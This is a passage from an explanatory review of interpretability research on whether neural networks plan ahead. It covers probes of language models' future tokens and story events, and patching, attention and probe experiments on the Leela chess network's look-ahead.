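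To look for alternative routes in the model's states, the researchers gave each puzzle two correct routes and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. They measured how much information the prompt states contained about the correct route that the model did not write, and divided this by the information about the decoy. The ratio was 7.6 on short routes, where the model was right 92 percent of the time, and 1.45 on long routes, where it was right 60 percent of the time. Models trained to predict several tokens at once had ratios of 6.3 on short routes and 1.8 on long ones.

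The decoy is a good baseline because the prompt lists its connections too, so merely copying the prompt would not obviously favour the unused correct route. But the experiment tests only whether information about a route can be read from the model's states. A model could produce a high ratio without comparing routes, for example by marking every node that lies on some path to the goal. For natural text, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues asked only which earlier states are informative about the next few decisions, and found that the most recent ones are. This does not give a planning horizon for ordinary writing.

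### The horizon during chain of thought

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined whether models that reason in writing represent the whole argument before they start or work it out as they go. Their probe, Tele-Lens, uses the state at one position and layer to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning or the final answer. They used it on 12 tasks with Qwen3-32B and with a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on those tasks.

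One task was parity, in which the model goes through a list in writing to decide whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times. In the smaller model, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 51 percent after the second-to-last digit, no better than a guess, and 97 percent after the last. In Qwen3-32B, the probability rose from 51 to 94 percent.

The whole list is in the prompt, so a model could in principle compute the answer from the start. But the models perform close to chance on parity when they must answer without written reasoning. The probe therefore probably had no early answer to detect, and we can infer little from the result about tasks that a model can solve in one pass.

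On questions of common sense and general knowledge, the probe often predicted the right answer within the first few tokens of the reasoning. On almost all tasks, however, it was less accurate than the model answering directly without reasoning. Xu and colleagues therefore interpret the early signal as a rough impression of the answer and not as a worked-out plan. When predicting upcoming tokens, the smaller model's probe had the correct token among its top five predictions more than half the time for the next two positions. Accuracy generally declined after that, and the probe could predict further ahead only on tasks where the written steps follow a regular pattern.

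The probe could also predict how long the reasoning on parity would be. This may not show that the model had planned the whole solution, because the reasoning grows in proportion to the list, whose length is visible in the prompt. The prediction was much less reliable on a task about finding connections in a graph, where the length of the reasoning can't be inferred from the input in this way.

Xu and colleagues compared their probe with random guessing and with direct answers. They did not change any activations to test whether the model used what the probe found. Their negative results, like those from any probe, are only weak evidence.

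### Future events in stories

A model's states can contain information about a whole response before the model writes any of it. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained probes on the states from which a model produces its first token. The probes predicted properties such as the length of the response, the number of reasoning steps, and which animal would appear in a story. They did better than random guessing, including on prompts from a different dataset.

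But random guessing is a weak baseline. A person could tell from the request alone that an essay will be longer than a one-line answer, and a story prompt may suggest one animal more than another. The probes may have detected features of the prompt that make a certain response likely, even if the model had not yet decided on its response.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each from the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model divided the stories into 23,355 events and labelled each with one or more kinds of change: within a character, in a relationship between characters, or in the outside world. Human readers checked 30 of the stories, and a majority accepted 91.9 percent of the events in them. At the end of each event, a linear probe predicted the labels of later events.

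The probes' score is average precision, which is 1 if the probe ranks every event that has the label above every event that doesn't. For the next event, the probes on the four models scored between 0.64 and 0.75, which was 0.19 to 0.28 higher than a constant guess based on how common each label is. The probes stayed significantly above the constant guess for at least four events in every model, and for nine in Gemma.

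The text-only predictors received the same part of the story. A separate embedding model turned it into a list of 3,072 numbers, and the same kind of simple classifier made predictions from them. For the next event, the probes beat the better of the two main text-only predictors by 0.04 to 0.09. From the second event onwards, the probes had no reliable advantage over both. Most of the apparent horizon of four or more events could therefore come from what the story so far makes likely. A stronger text predictor might also reduce the probes' advantage on the next event.

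Jung and colleagues also steered one of the models, OLMo, along the direction that their probe used to predict social events. With 100 stories per condition, adding the direction raised the average share of social events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24 points. Stronger steering raised the share by 26 points and lowered it by 33, but seven of the 100 stories written with the direction added at this strength contained no events at all. The same method failed in Gemma, although Gemma's events were the easiest to predict. Strong steering in either direction reduced social events in Gemma's stories and often damaged the text.

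The steering acted on every token of the story, so it could have made each sentence more about relationships as the model wrote it, without changing any representation of a coming event. To test whether the model uses such a representation, an experiment would have to alter the state at the end of one event, leave the later states alone, and check whether the next event changes.

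## Future moves that shape the current move in a chess network

Probes on language models can often recover later words, but few of those experiments tested whether the model uses the information. Jenner and colleagues tested this in Leela's chess network by changing what it stores at the square where a piece will land one turn later and measuring the effect on its output for the current move. Earlier studies had found learned algorithms in networks that researchers trained on simple tasks for study. Leela's network comes from a project to build a strong chess program, so it is better evidence of what ordinary training can produce.

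### The network and its training

The network has 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2. Each of its 15 layers has 24 attention heads and an unusually small feed-forward part, so the design relies heavily on attention. For every square, the input gives the piece on it and lists the squares that some type of piece could reach from it in one move. The network starts with these connections but has to learn which of them belong to which piece.

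In a standard transformer, the attention weight between two positions depends on the contents of those positions. Leela's network adds a term computed from the whole board. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a design of this kind with a white rook on c1. The standard part of the score picks out important pieces, and the added part picks out squares a rook's move away. Together they direct the attention of the rook's square to a pinned black knight on c5.

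After the last layer, the output head computes two lists of numbers for each square, one for its role as a starting square and one for its role as a landing square. The logit of a move from square s to square t is the dot product of the two relevant lists:

$$\text{logit}(s\to t)=a_s\cdot b_t$$

The score of a knight move to g6 depends only on the final activations at the knight's current square and at g6. If the network computes something elsewhere on the board, such as whether a rook could give mate on h4, the result has to reach one of these two squares before the end of the pass to affect the score. Because of this structure, Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

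The network learned from games in which an earlier model chose its moves by tree search. Such a search follows many lines of play from the current position and visits the more promising first moves more often. As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* explains, the training target for each position is the share of visits that each move received. If N(m) is the number of visits to move m, and p(m) is the probability that the network gives it, training minimizes

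$$-\sum_m \frac{N(m)}{\sum_{k}N(k)}\,\ln p(m)$$

For example, if a search makes 600 of its 800 visits to one move, the target for that move is 75 percent. A second output head, the value head, learns to predict whether the player will win, draw or lose. Like the network trained on Stockfish's estimates, Leela learns from the results of searches but doesn't receive the lines they examined.

A slightly smaller version of the network reached ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess without any search, far better than most amateurs but below the best human players. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* later measured lower Lichess ratings, between 2099 and 2306, for the version that Jenner and colleagues studied.

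### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, which software had extracted from human games. Each has one winning first move and comes with its principal variation, the best line for both sides, which had to be at least three moves long. The first experiments on such puzzles gave noisy and often small effects. In the post announcing the paper, lead author Erik Jenner suggested that many of the puzzles were still too easy to solve by pattern matching.

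To remove the easy puzzles, the researchers used Little Demon 2, a much weaker version of Leela with 390,000 parameters. A puzzle stayed in the collection only if it met three conditions:

- Little Demon 2 gives no more than 10 percent probability to any of the player's own moves in the principal variation.
- Leela gives at least 50 percent to every one of those moves.
- Little Demon 2 gives at least 50 percent to the opponent's reply, which means that the reply is fairly obvious.

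About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5 percent of the original collection. The researchers used only puzzles that Leela solved because they needed to know which future move to look for. When Leela fails a puzzle, it may be representing any one of many wrong lines.

One of their examples is the mate in two from earlier, which begins with a knight sacrifice on g6. Black's king is on h8, and when the h-pawn takes the knight, it opens the h-file, so White's rook can move from d4 to h4 and give mate. The question is whether information the network stores at h4, the target square of the third move, affects its choice of the knight move.

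### Choosing the altered boards

Activation patching copies activations from a second board. When Jenner and colleagues used another random puzzle as that board, many parts of the network appeared important because almost everything differed between the two boards. Changing the original board slightly by hand gave clearer results if the change spoiled the best move in a way that wasn't obvious. The researchers used Little Demon 2 to choose these changes automatically.

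For each puzzle, a program generates a few hundred legal variants. Each variant adds a pawn, removes a pawn, or moves one other piece to an empty square. A variant must reduce Leela's probability for the original best move to less than 10 percent, while lowering Little Demon 2's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. The program also rejects variants that make the position much better for the player, because the original move's probability may fall only because a much better move has become available, such as capturing an exposed queen. Of the remaining variants, the program picks the one that changes Little Demon 2's output least.

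In the example, the altered square is h6. It lies between h4 and the black king, so a piece there would block the rook's check and the knight sacrifice would fail. A black pawn attacking g6 might also spoil the knight move, but Little Demon 2 would probably react to such a direct threat, so the program would reject the variant.

### Patching the square of a future move

The researchers replace one square's activations after one layer with those from the altered board. They then run the rest of the pass as usual and record how far the log odds of the best move fall.

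In the early layers, replacing h6 does the most damage, because the two boards don't differ anywhere else. In the late layers, the most important square is g6, where the output head reads the score of the knight move. Jenner and colleagues expected both results from the design of the network. They didn't expect the result in the middle layers, where the most important square is h4, even though no piece will land there until White's second turn.

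Across the whole puzzle collection, replacing the third move's target square after layer 10 lowers the log odds of the best move by 1.88 on average, which would take a move from 50 percent to 13 percent. As a demanding comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, excluding the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. This maximum averages only 0.55, which would take a move from 50 percent to 37 percent.

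The result is good evidence that Leela's choice depends on information stored at the future square. In the example, h4 looks the same on both boards, so the patch can only change information that the network has brought there from elsewhere. This excludes the simplest alternative, that h4 matters because of a piece that stands on it now. But the information might still describe only the current position. For example, the network might store at h4 that something blocks the h-file, and a learned rule about knight sacrifices on g6 might use that fact without representing the rook's move.

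The squares of the opponent's reply don't have a comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. They also don't know why the network seems to store this information much more on landing squares than on starting squares.

The effect varies widely around the average. In *38.3*, an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Jenner told Filan (2024) that some puzzles show no effect. In others, a small intervention often lowers the probability of the best move from 50 or 60 percent to about 10 percent. Jenner had looked at some of the puzzles without an effect and could explain many of them, but he acknowledged that his explanations might not convince readers.

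### Heads that connect future and present squares

If information at h4 influences the knight move, something has to carry it to g6. To find out what, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time. L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect.

In each pass, a head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of a receiving and a sending square. In 29.8 percent of the puzzles, the largest weight in head L12H12 moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square (from h4 to g6 in the example). Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time" because it goes from a later move to an earlier one.

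They then set this single weight to zero. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, the log odds of the best move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 percent to 18 percent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. It is remarkable that one weight can matter so much when the network computes about 1.5 million attention weights per pass. The timing also fits, because the third move's target is important up to about layer 11 and the first move's target dominates after layer 12. In the large majority of puzzles, however, removing the weight has a smaller effect. Other heads may carry the information there, or Leela may not depend on it.

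Look-ahead also requires the network to work out what the future move would achieve. In many heads, the attention pattern closely follows the legal moves of one type of piece. Jenner and colleagues inspected the patterns by eye and identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360. A rook head connects h4 with the squares a rook there could reach, even while the rook is still on d4. The network could therefore use these heads to compute the effects of a future move.

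To test this, the researchers took the heads for the type of piece that makes the third move and cut every link from that move's target square except the one to the piece's starting square. They used only puzzles that continue after the third move, because otherwise there might be nothing further to work out. In 60 percent of these puzzles, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other types of piece, or the same heads at a random square, had little effect.

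This is the main evidence for claim 3, that the network computes the consequences of a future step and uses them in the current choice. The two comparisons show that the damage depends on the kind of head and the square. But the same rook heads also carry facts about the present, such as which pieces stand on the h-file, so the comparisons don't show that the heads were carrying consequences of a future move.

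Picking heads by eye could also lead researchers to find the pattern they expect. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found similar components in a newer Leela network without picking heads by eye. They trained sparse replacements for the attention and feed-forward layers, then tested the features against written chess rules. One feature is active on squares that the player's knight can reach. In the sample, the rule held every time the feature was active, and the feature was active on 61 percent of the squares that fit the rule. These features track moves that are possible now, so they are evidence that the network represents piece movement, but not that it uses this for future moves.

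### Reading the third move with a probe

The attention weights in L12H12 suggested a design for a probe. The head gives a large weight to a pair of squares when their activations match in a particular way, so Jenner and colleagues trained a probe that looks for a similar match. It takes the first move's target square t₁ as given and calculates how likely each square y is to be the third move's target t₃:

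$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\left((h_y^L)^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_{t_1}^L+c\right)$$

Here h with the index y is the list of 768 numbers that the network holds for square y after layer L. The matrix U compresses this list to 32 numbers, and V does the same for the list at t₁. The probe multiplies the two short lists number by number and adds the products to score how well y matches t₁. Softmax then turns the scores of all 64 squares into probabilities, and c is a learned constant. The probe is bilinear, meaning that its score is linear in each of the two lists. A second probe of the same form uses the third move's target to predict the square the piece will come from.

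The researchers trained the probes on 70 percent of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy for the third move's target mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92 percent after layer 12. The same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights reached only 15 percent.

The low score on the random network shows that the probe can't compute the continuation by itself. But a random network also lacks the information about the present position that a trained network learns to represent, such as which lines are open and which pieces can't move. A probe could use this information to predict where the next piece will land. A trained network that fails the puzzles would be a better comparison, but Jenner and colleagues don't report one. The 92 percent figure also applies only to puzzles with a single best continuation that Leela finds.

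An accurate probe establishes only claim 1, that the future move can be read from the activations. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often makes Leela play worse, but that random changes can have a similar effect. He also had no experiment in which adding a direction made the network choose a different move. The patching and attention experiments likewise show only that the interventions make the network worse at choosing the correct move.

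### Look-ahead or a large stock of patterns

A reader of Jenner's post objected that Leela might have learned patterns that span several moves. Suppose a network has learned from many games that a knight move to g6 is promising if the black king is on h8, a white piece covers g8, and a white rook can reach the h-file. It then learns that the sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4.

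With enough exceptions, such a pattern gives the right answer in nearly every position of this type without the network having to follow the line move by move. The pattern also depends on information about h4, so patching that square would damage the pattern just as it would damage look-ahead.

A network that relied on a learned pattern would differ from one that followed the line of moves in unfamiliar positions. If the training games never included a piece that could block the rook's check, the network relying on the pattern would still favour the sacrifice when such a piece was present. A network that followed the line could combine what it has learned about bishop moves and blocked checks to reject the sacrifice, even the first time such a position came up.

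Jenner replied that he saw no sharp boundary between the two. A rule might apply only to these exact squares. A slightly more general one would also cover the mirror image of the position, and a still more general one would cover any pawn that can't safely capture because it shields its king. The most general would be an algorithm that works in any position. He guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle of this range.

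The paper's best argument against a collection of separate patterns is that many kinds of position seem to share the same mechanisms. L12H12 connects the landing squares of the first and third moves in puzzles with different pieces on different squares. The probe also uses a single pair of small matrices to find the third move's target in thousands of puzzles outside its training set. Separate detectors for separate tactics would not need to store landing squares in a common format. Still, the probe's training and test puzzles come from the same collection and probably share many tactics. A harder test would withhold one type of tactic from the probe's training and check whether it can still find the landing squares in puzzles that use that tactic.

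The critic suggested instead removing one tactical theme from the data that teach a network to predict forced mates, but leaving it in the data that teach it to choose moves. If the network follows the line, it should still recognize that the theme leads to mate. Jenner expected a narrow theme to carry over even if the network didn't follow the line, because the two predictions share most of the network, so a positive result might not show that it does.

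*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by the same critic, reports a simpler test of Leela's value head. If the network chooses a move because it has found a forced mate, it should also predict a win. The test used 1,895 composed chess problems, each with a single winning move. Leela's first choice was correct in slightly more than half of them. But its average predicted chance of winning was only about 40 percent for the mates it solved, and about 30 percent for those it missed.

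This suggests that Leela often finds the first move of a mate without finding the mate itself. Jenner replied that these problems are so hard that many of the correct first moves may be lucky, whereas his own collection leaves out puzzles where a weak network finds the move. The critic concedes that the results are consistent with Leela relying mostly on patterns, with look-ahead sometimes helping.

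The NeurIPS version of Jenner and colleagues' paper adds experiments on the value head. They repeated their interventions but measured the predicted chance of winning instead of the probability of the best move, with broadly similar results. Patching the third move's target square lowers Leela's predicted chance of winning, and ablating L12H12 lowers the log odds of a win by 0.49. So the information at the future square affects the network's assessment of the position as well as its choice of move. A pattern detector could also affect both, because both output heads read from the same 15 layers.

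Jenner and colleagues called their findings "an existence proof" of learned look-ahead in the preprint and "clear evidence" in the published version, though the main numbers are the same. The newer wording is more accurate, because a proof would have to rule out the pattern explanation.

Studies of similar networks don't settle the question either. Ruoss and colleagues tested a 9-million-parameter version of their chess transformer on Fischer random chess, in which the pieces start on shuffled squares. It was rated 1539, compared with 2054 in ordinary fast games. The drop shows that the network relies on familiar positions, although the shuffled start mainly affects the opening, and a larger network might adapt better. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network that consistently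 chose legal moves in positions very unlike its training data and found strong moves in unusual puzzles. It couldn't have done this by memorizing positions, but it might have combined learned patterns in new ways.

### What the weaker network doesn't rule out

A rule simple enough for Little Demon 2 to learn and apply can't explain why Leela solves puzzles that the smaller network fails. But Leela has about 280 times as many parameters, so it could have learned many subtler heuristics.

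The selection also favours one kind of tactic. In 83 percent of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47 percent of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Most effects are much stronger in these same-square puzzles than in the others, although the general pattern is the same in both groups.

L12H12 is the exception. In puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, removing the single weight does less damage than removing the other 4,095 together, whereas across the whole collection it does more. Jenner and colleagues suggest the head may have a different function in those puzzles. The most striking single result may therefore reflect a mechanism for sacrifices rather than look-ahead in general.

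In a typical sacrifice, the first move and the opponent's reply share a target square, so L12H12 could be linking the third move to the reply rather than to the first move. But in puzzles where the two squares differ, cutting the link to the reply's target had even less effect than cutting the link to the first move's target.

Solved puzzles can't show what happens when Leela fails. The preprint argued that there was no reason to expect a network that chooses the wrong move to represent the best line. The published version says only that researchers wouldn't know which line to look for. Later results justified the change. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeated the three kinds of experiment on 8,648 puzzles that a middle layer solves but the final output gets wrong. The future move could still be read from the network, and interventions on it still affected the output, though somewhat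 less strongly.

A bigger gap in the evidence concerns ordinary positions. Jenner wrote that the mechanisms appear to be much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in normal play. He told Filan that look-ahead probably always runs to some extent, but matters little where heuristics are enough to choose the move. The experiments can't test that guess because they used selected puzzles.

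The findings also don't identify the algorithm. Leela might start from an attractive mate on h4 and favour a move that prepares it, or it might consider several first moves and work out what could follow each. Tracing one line per puzzle can't distinguish between these possibilities. Cruz later looked for several lines, and also found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Jenner thought it unlikely that Leela contains a general search with a separate, replaceable goal, which is one reason he considered the findings only mildly useful for AI safety.

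## Whether the chess network compares lines and plays the best one

Jenner and colleagues traced one line of play in each puzzle, so their work doesn't show whether Leela compares several lines and picks the best. To find out, researchers need positions where Leela has more than one serious candidate move, or a method for following several candidate moves through the same forward pass. They also need to check that the comparison determines which move Leela plays, because Leela sometimes ranks the winning move first in a middle layer and then plays a different one.

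### Puzzles sorted by landing squares

Cruz first divided the puzzles into types, because Leela handles sacrifices differently from other tactics. Each type's label has one digit per move, and moves to the same square share a digit. The mate in two from the previous section is type 112, because the knight and the pawn that captures it both land on g6 and the rook then lands on h4. In type 123, all three moves land on different squares. In type 122, the opponent's reply lands on a new square and the player then captures there.

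L12H12, the head that links the landing squares of the third and first moves, matters mainly in type 112. Replacing its output there lowers the log odds of the best move by 0.73, the largest effect of any head in the three-move puzzles. Type 111, a series of captures on one square, depends more on two heads in layer 11. No single head has a large effect in types 122 and 123. In type 123, patching the third move's landing square still has a moderate effect, so Leela seems to use the information on that square. Many heads with small individual effects may carry it.

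In five-move puzzles, patching the landing square of the fifth move (the player's third turn) also makes the network worse at choosing the first move in most puzzle types. The effect is strong in type 11223, where the opponent captures two pieces in a row. It is weaker in 11234 and almost absent in 11233, where the fifth move captures a piece that has just arrived. In 2,200 seven-move puzzles, patching the seventh move's square has only a small effect, and a probe finds that square only slightly more often than the same probe on a random network. Cruz places the limit of Leela's look-ahead at about this distance. The seven-move puzzles passed a looser filter than the others, so simple heuristics may solve more of them.

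The third and fifth moves follow the same rule. A future landing square matters most when the two moves before it share a square, less when all three squares differ, and least when the move captures the piece that has just landed. L12H12 roughly follows this rule too, and in some five-move puzzles it links the fifth move's square directly to the first's. A mechanism that works at several distances is hard to explain as separate stored patterns for separate tactics. But some puzzle types, such as 12334, don't fit the rule, and responding to a certain arrangement of squares is itself a kind of pattern matching. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

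A line of play is only as good as the opponent's best answer to it, so a search would need to use the opponent's replies. The evidence that the network does this is weak. Probes can predict the landing squares of the opponent's moves with high accuracy, but patching a separate square of an opponent's move has no significant direct effect in any puzzle type.

### Positions with two good moves

To test whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it gives at least 30 percent probability to each of two first moves, A and B. After either one, Leela had to give at least 70 percent to a single reply and then to a single follow-up. The solution had to be one of these two lines, be exactly three moves long and not end in mate. The first and third moves of both lines had to land on four different squares, so that a patch could damage one line at a time. Of about 4 million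 puzzles on Lichess, 609 met these conditions.

The altered boards had to spoil both lines. Cruz then copied single squares from them into the normal run, as in the earlier patching experiments. Damaging the landing square of B's first move consistently raised the log odds of A, and damaging that of B's third move often did too. The same held when the lines were swapped. This is good evidence that one pass can hold information about two continuations, and that information about each affects the choice.

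It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the output formula produces this shift automatically. If z is a move's logit, the log odds of A are

$$\text{log odds}(A)=z_A-\ln\Big(e^{z_B}+\sum_{m\neq A,B}e^{z_m}\Big)$$

Anything that lowers B's logit therefore raises A's log odds. Suppose A and B each have 45 percent and all other moves share the remaining 10 percent. If a patch lowers B's logit by 1 and leaves A's unchanged, A rises to 63 percent and B falls to 23 percent. A change in A's own logit would be more informative, because damage to B's line could change A's logit only through an interaction inside the network.

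Cruz found little sign that the two lines interact in L12H12. The head links each line's third move to the same line's first move, with no significant links between the lines. The network appears to process the lines in parallel until the output head turns their scores into probabilities.

Cruz also writes that damaging one line often makes the network choose the other, but the paper reports average shifts in log odds and doesn't count how often the preferred move changed. A small shift is enough to reverse the order of two moves that start with nearly equal odds, but in roughly half to two thirds of the puzzles the odds were not nearly equal. The samples are also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each of the four types the paper plots.

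Positions with several checkmates gave less clear results. Lichess had no puzzles of type 112 in which Leela's top two moves both led to mate in two, so Cruz composed some by hand. Leela sometimes chose neither mate. In these positions, L12H12 also linked the third move of one line to the first move of the other. These links could help Leela compare the two lines, or they could mean that the head matches squares by their general features without tracking which line they belong to.

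In ten other puzzles, a single first move allowed two different mates on the third move. In the clearest of these, both mating squares added support for the first move, though L12H12's contribution was small. A search would not rate the first move higher because of the second mate, since the player needs only one. One would expect the support to add up if the network were instead combining favourable signs.

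### Following rival moves through a larger network

Lin and colleagues used a method that doesn't require knowing the relevant squares in advance. They studied BT4, a larger Leela network with 15 layers, 32 heads per layer and 1,024 numbers per square. They trained sparse features for both its attention and its feed-forward parts, with 16,384 of each kind per layer and 30 active on a square at a time. Including attention fills a gap in the tracing of Claude, which copied the attention patterns without explaining them. The features are approximate, and in some layers they account for little more than 60 percent of the variation in the original output.

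To trace a move, the researchers remove one feature at a time from the network's activations and record the change in the move's probability. They select the most influential features, then remove earlier ones to see which later ones change. They call the resulting diagram a reasoning pathway.

One of their diagrams covers a mate in two with the same moves as the previous section's example, a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook mate on h4. A group of rook-attack features is active on h4, and later features carry this information to g6. So a different method leads to a similar explanation of a different Leela network, at least in this position.

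#### A mate in one at 28.8 percent

In the main example, BT4 fails to rank an immediate checkmate first. White's queen, supported by a bishop on d3, can give mate by taking a pawn on h7. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1 percent for a queen capture on d7.

The network represents the facts that make the queen's capture mate. Attention features in layers 1, 7 and 8 carry the information that the bishop on d3 controls h7. When Lin and colleagues removed these three features, the probability the network gave the mating move fell to 23.4 percent. Subtracting twice the features' normal contribution lowered it to 0.7 percent, but this goes beyond removing information and may put the network in an unnatural state.

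Another feature marks squares that a black rook defends. It is active on g7, where a knight blocks the rook's path, but not on h7. Copying its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, lowered the probability of the mate to 9.3 percent. This is a better test than ablation because it inserts specific false information. But that information is about the current board, so the experiment is not evidence of look-ahead over several moves.

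The most surprising influence is White's own pawn on g2, which has no obvious part in the mate. Removing the pawn from the board raises the probability of the mate to 91.7 percent, and removing only the feature that detects the pawn raises it to 90.6 percent. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the pawn making White's position look well defended, which favours cautious moves. Their tests of this explanation had much smaller effects. Weakening a feature related to queen exchanges raised the probability of the mate by 3.6 percentage points, and copying a feature for rook threats to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points. Most of the pawn's influence on the move remains unexplained.

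#### How separate the pathways are

To see whether rival moves use the same computations, Lin and colleagues took the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two top moves and measured their overlap. If V₁ and V₂ are the two sets, the overlap is the number of features in both divided by the number in either:

$$O=\frac{|V_1\cap V_2|}{|V_1\cup V_2|}$$

The average overlap was 7.05 percent, which corresponds to about 13 shared features out of 100. For randomly chosen features, it would be 0.17 percent. The overlap was 13.7 percent when both moves started from the same square. It was 8.39 percent in positions where the network gave the two moves similar probabilities and 1.63 percent where it gave one a much higher probability.

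The second measure, cohesion, is how much removing an earlier feature changes a later one in the same move's set. The third, coupling, is the same quantity when the two features belong to different moves' sets. In positions with a strong preference, cohesion was 67.1 percent and coupling was 1.8 percent.

These numbers are consistent with the network processing candidate moves in parallel, as Lin and colleagues conclude. But the positions with a strong preference provide little evidence about whether it compares moves, because the second move has a probability of at most 10 percent there and the network may hardly have processed it. The output head also encourages the network to keep moves separate, because it computes each move's score from that move's own squares. Lin and colleagues note this design and find that influential features concentrate on those squares in the later layers.

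### Whether parallel evaluation is search

Leela's full program, which does search, shows what a single pass lacks. As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes it, the program builds a tree of positions. In each position it follows the move m with the highest value of

$$q_m+c\,p_m\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_m}$$

Here pₘ is the probability the network assigns to the move, nₘ is the number of visits to it so far, and qₘ is the average result of those visits. The total number of visits to all moves in the position is n, and c is a factor that grows slowly. At first the network's probabilities matter most, but the results of earlier visits gradually come to matter more.

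Suppose c is 2 and the program has made 100 visits. A quiet move with a probability of 60 percent, 90 visits and an average result of 0.1 scores 0.23. A sacrifice with a probability of 5 percent, 10 visits and an average result of 0.5 scores 0.59. The program examines the sacrifice next, despite the low probability the network gave it, because its earlier visits produced better results on average.

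A pass through 15 layers can't make thousands of such visits, but that alone doesn't rule out search. A simple search could follow every candidate move to a fixed depth in parallel and then choose the one with the best outcome. This would satisfy claim 4 even though the lines never interact before the final choice.

The network compares lines only if its scores for moves depend on their outcomes. Several heuristics could also raise and lower each move's score through equally separate pathways, and the network would then choose a move without computing what follows it. The two-line puzzles are the best evidence against this explanation, since the third move of each line affects the score of its first. But they have the same weakness as the original patching experiments, because a square where a piece will land later may also hold information about the current position.

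BT4's missed mate is evidence that it relies on heuristics. Checkmate ends the game, so if the network compared moves by their outcomes, an irrelevant pawn could not make it miss the mate. Such failures are rare. In a large sample of puzzles, BT4 solved 99.6 percent of mates in one, 97.0 percent of mates in two, 89.0 percent of mates in three, 77.6 percent of mates in four and 70.7 percent of mates in five. A limited-depth search would produce this decline, but so would learned patterns, because longer combinations are more varied and each one is rarer in training.

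### Playing strength layer by layer

If Leela's forward pass were a search that gradually improved its answer, one might expect each layer's provisional move to be a little better than the last. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* tested this with the logit-lens tournament described earlier, and also had the players that make these provisional moves face other programs on Lichess.

| Moves read after | Tournament rating | Lichess rapid rating |
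|---|---|---|
| Input only | 351 | 492 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 617 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 871 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 1008 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 1072 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1324 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1637 |
| Full network | 2268 | 2237 |

Strength rises quickly up to layer 5, barely changes until layer 10, and then climbs by more than 1,100 points in the last few layers. The middle layers may still be doing substantial work while strength is flat, because a result stored elsewhere, such as on the square of a future rook move, can't improve the provisional answer until it reaches the current move's own squares. L12H12 makes that transfer in layer 12, which fits the late rise.

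The order of the provisional moves doesn't look like a search either. In one mate-in-two puzzle, Black must sacrifice a knight on g3 and then mate with a rook on h6. The first layers favour captures, and layers 9 and 10 favour a queen check that loses the queen. The sacrifice ranks first after layer 11, drops from first place in layer 12, and is first again in the final output, with a probability of 88 percent.

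In layer 12, the rook move to h6 displaces it, with 52 percent. The researchers describe this as a positional move, but it is also the mating move that ends the solution, played one turn too early. Layer 12 may represent it as a future move, which the output head then scores as if Black could profitably play it at once. One puzzle can't establish this, but it is a reason not to assume that every provisional answer is a move the network is considering for the current turn.

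### Solutions that the output drops

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* calls a puzzle forgotten if some intermediate layer ranks the correct first move highest but the final output doesn't. After the same kind of filtering that Jenner and colleagues used, the researchers found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They required Leela to give more than 50 percent probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. Leela could therefore finish the forgotten combinations, but it didn't start them. They saw the same forgetting in several other Leela networks.

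The right move was a check in 76.9 percent of these puzzles and a capture in 77.9 percent. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 percent, and almost half the puzzles ended in checkmate. Leela replaced the right move with a quiet one in 68.3 percent of cases.

An intermediate layer might have ranked the right move first by luck, since the early and middle layers favour aggressive moves, which are often correct in puzzles. This makes it important to know whether look-ahead contributed to the intermediate solution.

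#### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

The forgotten puzzles show the same signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found in solved ones. A probe finds the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. In one forgotten mate in two, the right move has a final probability of 5.8 percent. Cutting the single link in L12H12 from the third move's square to the first's lowers that probability to 1.0 percent, so the look-ahead still supports the right move, but not strongly enough for the network to choose it.

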